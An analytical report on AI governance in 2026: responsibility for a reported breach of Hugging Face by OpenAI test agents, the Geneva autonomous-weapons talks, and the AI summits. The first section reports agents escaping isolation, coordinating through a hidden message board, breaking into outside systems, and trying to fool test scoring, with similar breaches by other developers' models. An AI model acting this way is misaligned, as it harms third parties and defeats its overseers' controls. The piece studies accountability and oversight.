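Promises may do more good as drafts of future laws, as they did for SB 53. OpenAI once opposed that law but has since asked California to extend it to models still in training. The law's reporting rules should not be credited for this change, because they had not required OpenAI to disclose the hack that exposed the gap in its coverage.

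## Who was responsible when AI agents entered outside systems in 2026

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Nobody at OpenAI told its AI agents to attack another company, but several groups of employees saw warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and testing continued. Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Deciding who was responsible is difficult, and lawmakers' remedies depend on who is held responsible.

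### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one official responsible for what many of them did together. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means, and that it is better to judge each person's own part.

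Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, restated his two tests. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An employee therefore isn't excused because a colleague would have done the same thing, since the colleague could say that too and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse executives who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they could not have predicted the particular mistake.

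Thompson still thought that some responsibility is left over. After a big oil spill, an investigator may identify everyone who made a mistake and find that the damage is out of proportion to their combined mistakes. Braham and van Hees (2009) replied in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short, mainly because of the methods they use. In practice, a company can blame the complexity of its organisation for unclear responsibility when the real reason is that it hasn't told anyone who decided what.

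In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and added three more obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and choose many of the steps, which makes it more tempting to blame the computer.

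A person can cause harm without being accountable or liable for it. In the hospital overdose, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all helped cause the harm. The manager who drew up the rota may be accountable, meaning she has to explain her decisions and face consequences if they were bad. The hospital is probably liable, meaning a court can make it pay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that an explanation that can't lead to any consequence provides only "answerability".

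### What people at OpenAI knew

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and left each other messages on an improvised message board. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that reviewed the incident, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

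The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team inside OpenAI | Not public | Saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May | Leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of what it had seen |
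| OpenAI's on-call staff | Whether to stop the evaluation | Traced a security alert to the message board on 27 June | Let the evaluation continue |
| OpenAI's incident leaders | The response to an outage that agents caused on 4 July | Knew of a security problem, but not what the message board meant | Had the service repaired, after which testing resumed |
| Hugging Face | Its own servers | Detected the intrusion itself | Contained it and announced it on 16 July |
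| OpenAI as a company | The models, the tests and their safeguards | Traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |
| METR and Redwood Research | Their analysis, within limits OpenAI set | Studied records mainly from 7 to 13 July | Published a report on 26 August |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Learned of the hack after it became public | Demanded records from August; California sued in November |

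On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were the intruder. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

The table shows a pattern Thompson described, in which the people who know about a defect lack the power to fix it and the people with the power don't know about it. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May had information that the leaders needed in July. The on-call staff came closest to having both the knowledge and the power. If they had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, the attack might not have happened. But they may not have known what the other team had seen a month earlier, and OpenAI has not published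 enough to show whether their decision was careless.

The decision not to monitor these tests closely is a better candidate for blame. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Somebody at OpenAI could have decided otherwise, so this choice meets both of Thompson's tests better than anything the on-call staff did. The decision would be harder to attribute if it was spread over several people or years, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether it was.

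CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can answer that it had tested its restrictions and that the agents exploited unknown flaws. That is a fair defence against the charge that it should have foreseen this particular attack, but a poor one under Thompson's test, which depends only on whether mistakes of that kind were likely. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet in May, so another escape was likely enough to meet that test.

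OpenAI accepted blame as a company. In its August account, it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The account lists OpenAI as its only author.

### Breaches at Anthropic and in Australia

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In each, Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest misconfigured test to April and Anthropic's announcement to 30 July.

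When a test runs in an outside environment, the developer supplies the model and decides what to test, while a contractor supplies the environment. Each can assume that the other is watching. The victims controlled only their own defences and did not know that anyone was running a test. The gap between April and July suggests that nobody was checking these tests for real break-ins, although Anthropic evidently had the records it needed to find them.

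Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Meta and Anthropic made their admissions within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's disclosure probably helped prompt theirs.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which a group of nonprofits filed against five AI developers, alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It cites a BBC report of 23 September that attributed an intrusion into an Australian government website to an OpenAI agent. OpenAI controlled the agent and its safeguards, and the Australian government, which controlled the database, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. California's lawsuit also cites intrusions into Australian government websites, so a Californian official is asking a Californian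 court to judge conduct whose effects were partly in Australia.

Some victims learned of intrusions before the public did. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first public statement that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. The total number of losses of control is disputed. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 by the time of the lawsuit but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested it.

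### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma, a model the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named in 1985, explains why a group may fail to act even when every member wants somebody to. Each of N people can act at a personal cost *c*. If at least one does, everyone gains a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. Each would therefore act if nobody else did, but would rather leave it to someone else.

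Suppose each of N people holds back with probability *q*. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who holds back gets *b* unless the other N − 1 people all hold back too, which averages *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)). People are willing to choose at random only if the two choices are worth the same, which requires *q*^(N−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all N hold back is then (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1)).

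| People who could act | Chance that each one acts, if acting costs half the benefit | Chance that nobody acts, if acting costs half the benefit | Chance that nobody acts, if acting costs a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |

Adding people makes it more likely that no one acts, because each person relies more on the others. Making it easier to act has a much larger effect than shrinking the group. With ten people, reducing the burden of acting from half the benefit to a tenth lowers the chance that no one acts from 46% to 8%.

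The model fits some of what happened. An engineer who stops an important run personally faces lost work, annoyed colleagues and embarrassment if the alarm was false, while the whole company and its potential victims share the benefit. Companies face similar incentives when deciding whether to disclose problems. Any developer that searched its old tests and published what it found would have warned all the others, but it would have taken the bad publicity alone. OpenAI's admission reduced the bad publicity the next developer could expect, and Anthropic's search followed. But Anthropic may not have suspected a problem until OpenAI described one.

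The model assumes that everyone knows somebody needs to act, and at OpenAI this was often untrue. The leaders who responded to the outage did not understand the message board's significance. The on-call staff reviewed the June alert and decided that the evaluation could continue, so they may have misjudged the danger rather than left it to someone else. Adding people helps when the problem is noticing a danger. If each person independently has a 20% chance of noticing, the chance that nobody does is 64% with two people, 33% with five and 11% with ten. A company therefore needs many people watching and a clear rule about who decides.

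The model also treats the parties as equals. Hugging Face had much more at stake than anyone else because the agents were on its servers, and it acted without waiting for help. State regulators could not have volunteered in June, since they didn't know about the tests and had no practical way to stop them.

### What the inquiries settled

Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve all its records of the breach. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. California opened its own investigation in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

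By then the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

The review by METR and Redwood gave the fullest independent account of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI, which had asked for it, limited it to events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May and June or the week it took OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. The review could therefore explain why agents joined the attack much better than why people failed to prevent it. The evidence on the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

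In September a UN scientific panel concluded that stopping this incident offered no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or try to restrain those models with written instructions. METR's evidence supports OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, and is a reason to investigate the other developers too. It doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as an employee isn't excused because a colleague would have done the same.

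Thompson criticised the September 11 commission for declining to judge individual officials. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed the commission and its credibility. Thompson understood the political reasons but thought the choice made the report less useful, because future officials need to know which decisions were wrong. A company has even stronger reasons to avoid naming employees, since it may have to defend them in court.

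California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas with redacted documents and blog posts. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control and fined both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the fine.

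The nonprofits' lawsuit, filed four days before California's, asks the court to stop the leading developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company) from building models more capable than their current best. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Suing all five avoids the question of which developer is to blame, but makes it harder to show that any one of them caused a particular harm.

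Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion is pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June, before the hack, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. The suit also names Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

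Responsibility for the Hugging Face breach has so far fallen on OpenAI as a company. The White House accord that followed in September calls for better controls but does not assign blame for the old ones.

### A named officer, strict liability and compulsory reports

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for an organisation's design. They would study past failures, watch for structural defects and recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame. He wants them to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, since overseers often learn most from friends inside the organisation. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed will face the same difficulty.

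Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including decisions about which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A record made beforehand would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. They also want people to be able to object without being punished, just as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line.

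In the volunteer's dilemma, naming an officer removes the temptation to wait for someone else, and protecting objectors reduces the burden of acting. But naming an officer can also make everyone else passive. Suppose an officer handles 95% of dangers correctly, and the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit. A colleague then has no reason to step in, because removing a 5% chance of failure isn't worth the burden. Five colleagues without an officer would fail about 6% of the time, so the officer barely helps. If the burden is half the benefit, the officer reduces the chance of failure from 42% to 5%. A named officer is therefore most valuable in a company where speaking up is hard.

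Two other objections concern blame. A company can make a junior officer the scapegoat, and an officer who fears blame may avoid useful but risky tests, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, whatever the outcome. That protects careful officers if the reviewers can resist public anger after a disaster.

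OpenAI adopted part of this remedy in August. Besides the 30-minute limit on resolving severe alerts, it set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. California alleges that when an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true, the new rules did not produce a quick stop, though the 30-minute limit may not have applied if OpenAI had classed the alert as less than severe.

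*Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm even if no one proves it was careless. Victims like Hugging Face wouldn't have to find out which OpenAI employee knew what in June. Strict liability could also apply to a developer and its testing contractor together, which would give them a strong reason to agree beforehand on who is watching. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits' complaint cites a California law under which a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim may still have to prove carelessness under that law, so it falls short of strict liability.

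Developers could object that the July breach happened during a safety test, and that strict liability would make them test less. Lawmakers could respond by also holding developers strictly liable for untested models, so that skipping tests would not let them avoid paying.

A harder problem is that damages depend on the harm done. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, so compensation might be small even though the incident was a serious warning. But no company could pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors in November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one, according to the complaint. Strict liability works best for harms between these extremes. Fines for poor containment, based on the danger a company created, would address near misses better.

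Compulsory incident reports would help narrow the gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 admitted ones. SB 53 wouldn't close that gap as it stands, because it makes several kinds of incident reportable only when they do actual harm. A better trigger would be any case where a model under test reaches a system outside the company without permission. Developers could reasonably complain that regulators would then receive too many trivial reports, such as those of an agent opening a public web page. The law could let developers report trivial cases in a monthly list and require notice within 72 hours when an agent enters someone else's system. It should also require them to tell the system's owner, who has the most urgent need to know and can often limit the damage.

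Reports can also give attackers ideas, which is a good reason to send technical details only to the regulator and the victim. The most serious objection is that reports become evidence against the companies that write them, as California's lawsuit has shown. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty, and lawmakers could offer AI companies similar protection. That protection would have to exclude reckless conduct and late reports, or a company could gain immunity by reporting a failure it had expected for weeks.

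## Consensus talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

One country's laws can't restrain another country's army. That takes a treaty, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva could have started negotiating it. Most of the 128 countries entitled to decide wanted to, but the rules let any one of them block the decision, and they settled for a vaguer task.

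Autonomous weapons are a different danger from an AGI that its builders can't control. But if governments ever tried to write a worldwide treaty on frontier models, they would also have to decide what to do when a few powerful states objected.

### The convention and its veto

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) aims to ban or limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a sixth on autonomous weapons.

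The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armies using them must distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), many governments want further rules mainly because whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest.

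The CCW's parties decide everything by consensus, even a meeting's agenda, whereas many international bodies let a majority settle procedural disputes. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has gradually changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he has a side in the dispute he reports on.

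The convention has produced little for a long time. Its newest protocol, from 2003, deals with explosives left behind after a war. The parties last restricted the use of a particular weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

### Ten years of expert talks

In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability can't pass to a machine. Governments building such weapons could easily accept the principles because they didn't forbid any.

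The group tried to go further in 2021 and failed. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, some delegations, particularly India's and Cuba's, objected to most of the draft report. The Belgian chair could only issue it as his own summary, so that year's review conference, a meeting the parties hold every five years, had little to build on.

A state may block a text because it wants weaker rules or because it thinks the text is too weak. Cuba, for example, probably wasn't trying to prevent rules altogether, since it later co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft resolution whose other sponsors included Austria, Brazil and Mexico.

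In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations record. "Instrument" can mean a binding treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so the parties could agree on the task while disagreeing about whether the result should be binding.

The experts' most revealing disagreement was over human control. In 2025 Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Russia considered the phrase too subjective. The Americans said the term was new and the laws of war contained no such requirement. They were right about the law, which is why supporters of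 new rules wanted the phrase.

By that November, 46 states had declared the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Reaching Critical Will reports that the parties' annual meeting that month, which was deliberately shortened, lasted 31 minutes.

The experts reached consensus on the elements in September 2026, after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending them. According to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the two delegations removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. This check would have changed how armies fight, which most of the 2019 principles could not do. The need for consensus had therefore weakened the content of a possible treaty before the review conference began to discuss its legal force.

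### The proposals for November

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the experts negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft the same year, as Løvold reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

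The United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Some opponents of a treaty argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

Russia raised procedural objections before substantive ones. The European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole observer session to stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to the conditions, Løvold reports. Two annual meetings on the existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas.

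Russia raised the same objection when the review conference opened on 16 November. The conference couldn't adopt an agenda, and delegates held most of the week's talks behind closed doors. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The dispute took up much of the five-day meeting, and Russia didn't have to defend its position on the weapons themselves.

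### How the wording changed

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the mandate weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key parts of Schialer's draft in square brackets, which mark disputed text. They were considering replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

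On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was later dropped. At about two in the morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

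The table compares what states asked for with what they adopted on 21 November.

| Text | Task | Product | Binding? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' mandate of 2023 | Consider and formulate | Elements of an instrument | Left open | 2026 |
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate | Protocol | Yes | 2027 |
| Peru's draft | Negotiate | Protocol | Yes | 2028 |
| US proposal | Develop | Instrument | No | After five years |
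| Mandate adopted | Elaborate, by consensus | Instrument | Left open | 2028 |

Removing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate matters much more than the disputed change of verb, because the experts can now fulfil the mandate with guidelines that forbid nothing. The new verb need not prevent a treaty, since the UN committee that drafted the 2024 convention on cybercrime, which Russia had proposed, had a mandate to "elaborate" it. The experts may recommend that their instrument become a binding protocol, but the parties would also have to agree to that by consensus.

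The mandate still goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since the experts must now produce an instrument and not only its elements. Its deadline is also three years earlier than the United States wanted.

Russia's share of responsibility for the result is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had filibustered while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation actively opposed negotiations. But Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding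 agreement.

These accounts are difficult to check because any state can veto a text. Once one state has blocked it, others that dislike it can stay quiet and look cooperative. Under a majority vote, they would have to state their positions.

### Why the least willing state decides

Suppose five states are deciding how strict a new rule should be, and the present rule has a strictness of 0. The states want levels of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9, and each prefers whatever is closest to the level it wants. The state that wants 1 is indifferent between 0 and 2 because both are one step away, so it refuses anything above 2. By the same reasoning, each state accepts at most twice what it wants.

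| Proposed strictness | States that accept it over 0 | By consensus | By majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All five, with the state that wants 1 indifferent | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | Those that want 2 (indifferent), 5, 7 and 9 | Fails | Passes |
| 5 | Those that want 5, 7 and 9 | Fails | Passes |
| 11 | Those that want 7 and 9 | Fails | Fails |

Consensus therefore allows at most 2. A majority would accept anything up to 10 if the only alternative were 0, but states can propose alternatives to one another's texts. A proposal of 5 then beats every rival, because the states that want 5, 7 and 9 vote for it over anything lower, and the states that want 1, 2 and 5 vote for it over anything higher. The majority settles at 5, which is what the middle state wants.

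If the least willing state wanted 0.5 instead of 1, the most that consensus allows would fall from 2 to 1, while the majority's choice would remain 5. If a sixth state joined and wanted no rule at all, consensus would produce nothing, but majority voting would still produce a rule between 2 and 5.

Even 2 is optimistic, because the others can't see what the least willing state would really accept. That state can claim that 1 is its limit, and the others will agree because 1 is better for them than 0. In Geneva the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A diplomat who says he has no authority to concede gains the same advantage whether or not it's true. This would explain why the other side's concessions overnight brought Russia no closer to accepting the word.

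The risk of a veto also grows with membership. If each of 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28% (0.99^128).

The model leaves out bargaining over other subjects. A state that cares little about autonomous weapons might drop its objection in return for help on another issue, which would raise the ceiling. The model also represents strictness as a single number, although a real treaty could be strict about weapons that target people and lenient about those that shoot down missiles.

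Its most important simplification is that states that lose a majority vote obey the result. A treaty binds only the states that join it. If the states that wanted 1 and 2 refused to join, the majority's rule of 5 would apply to only three of the five states. A majority vote in Geneva would have produced a mandate to negotiate, but it couldn't have made Russia or the United States accept the resulting protocol.

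### Ways round the veto

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the result as 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

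This vote was strong evidence that most governments wanted to move forward, but it overstated support for a treaty. The resolution used the same ambiguous word, "instrument", so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. Reuters counted about 100 states in favour of binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), while Løvold puts the number at 130. The resolution also asked the CCW to do the negotiating, which returned the question to the forum where five opponents could block 163 supporters.

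The convention itself offers a rarely discussed route to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that under Article 8 a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference, open to all states, if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. A few states could then no longer prevent negotiations from starting, but they might still block the result, because Article 8 requires a new protocol to be adopted in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

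Governments can also take a text blocked under a consensus rule to the General Assembly and vote on it, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. Days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020, so a state that stays out at first may join later. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

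Campaigners more often cite the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which supporters negotiated outside the CCW. The CCW had only restricted anti-personnel mines, while the 1997 treaty bans their use, production, stockpiling and sale. Negotiations can also move quickly when only willing states take part. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process for autonomous weapons.

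The drawback of the mine and cluster munitions treaties is their limited membership. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either one, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the mine treaty when the danger seemed remote, but have since left it because they fear an attack by Russia, which never gave up its mines.

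Suppose that in the five-state model, the states that want 5, 7 and 9 make a treaty without the great powers and settle by majority at 7, while the other two stay at 0. If the three own 60% of the world's autonomous weapons, the average strictness across all the weapons is 4.2, compared with 2 under consensus. If they own 20%, the average is 1.4. The treaty gives a higher average than consensus only if its members own more than two sevenths of the weapons, about 29%.

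By that measure China may matter more than Russia. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even asking for negotiations, so they are unlikely to join a treaty soon. China abstained, and the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". But the Guardian counted China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A treaty that included China would cover far more weapons and be harder for the other powers to dismiss.

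A treaty may also influence states that never join. Manufacturers, banks and allied armies may avoid a weapon that most of the world has banned, so the outsiders' strictness may rise above 0. This effect is probably weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines, which are easy to recognise. A drone that a person steers can look identical to one that picks its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other.

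### The case for staying in the room

Defenders of consensus argue that a rule on autonomous weapons is worth little unless the states that build them accept it, and that those states will take part only where they can't be outvoted. The veto also protects small countries when large blocs combine against them. Meyer described the difficulty as one of balance, since "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". Although Brazil had led the push for a binding treaty, he said on the last day that leaving with nothing would be terrible.

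This argument is strongest when the great powers might eventually change their positions. The American delegation's search for a compromise, if the diplomats described it accurately, is some evidence that they might. The September text is evidence against this, because the United States used its place in the talks to remove the human check. Keeping a great power in the talks lets other states influence it, but also lets it weaken their text.

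Two more years of discussion reduce what an eventual agreement can achieve, even if it is binding, because a ban is easier to agree on before armies have bought a weapon in large numbers and trained their soldiers to depend on it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports campaigners' claims that drones able to strike independently are already used in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

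Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted people could see it as a glass half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that the possibility of one was "still open; it's not closed", A News reports. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons states could prohibit under the laws of war and which they could only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

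Nakamitsu is right that nothing in the mandate rules out a treaty, but a treaty was also possible before the conference, and any party can still block one. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu regretted that, at a time of growing conflict and civilian deaths, the conference also failed to review how well countries were following the existing protocols.

The experts' work in 2027 will be better evidence than either side's statements. If their draft names weapons that nobody may use and restores some form of the human check, the two years will have produced a text that states could later make binding. If Russia again spends the sessions disputing who may speak, supporters of a treaty will have little reason to wait for 2028.

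Supporters of a treaty could also begin a parallel process now. The United States or Russia might then accept more in Geneva, because a treaty could be written without them if they refused. But a parallel process can also make supporters less willing to compromise. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. Some 50 states, many of them members of the stronger 2008 treaty, opposed it because they feared it would legitimise the newer ones, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus.

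## AI summits, safety institutes and rival international forums

In Geneva, any state could block a text for everyone. At the AI summits that Britain started in 2023, a government that dislikes the final declaration can refuse to sign, and the others publish it anyway. But the declarations aren't binding, and each host chooses its own theme, so governments can drop a subject without voting against it.

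Governments also discuss AI at the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether one problem needs one institution or several, and the record since 2023 is a first test of their arguments in the case of AI.

### Four declarations

The official texts are in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

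| Summit | Catastrophic risk | What governments undertook | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Study shared risks, develop national policies and support a research network | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of the governments represented |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "Severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, or models that evade human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China |
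| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | Help start a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, and widen access to AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China | The US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Take note of voluntary schemes for sharing tools, skills and research | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, Britain, China and Russia | No leading AI power |

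Counts of the New Delhi endorsers vary because more governments joined later. Fortune (2026) reported 88, the embassy's list has 89, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, gives 91.

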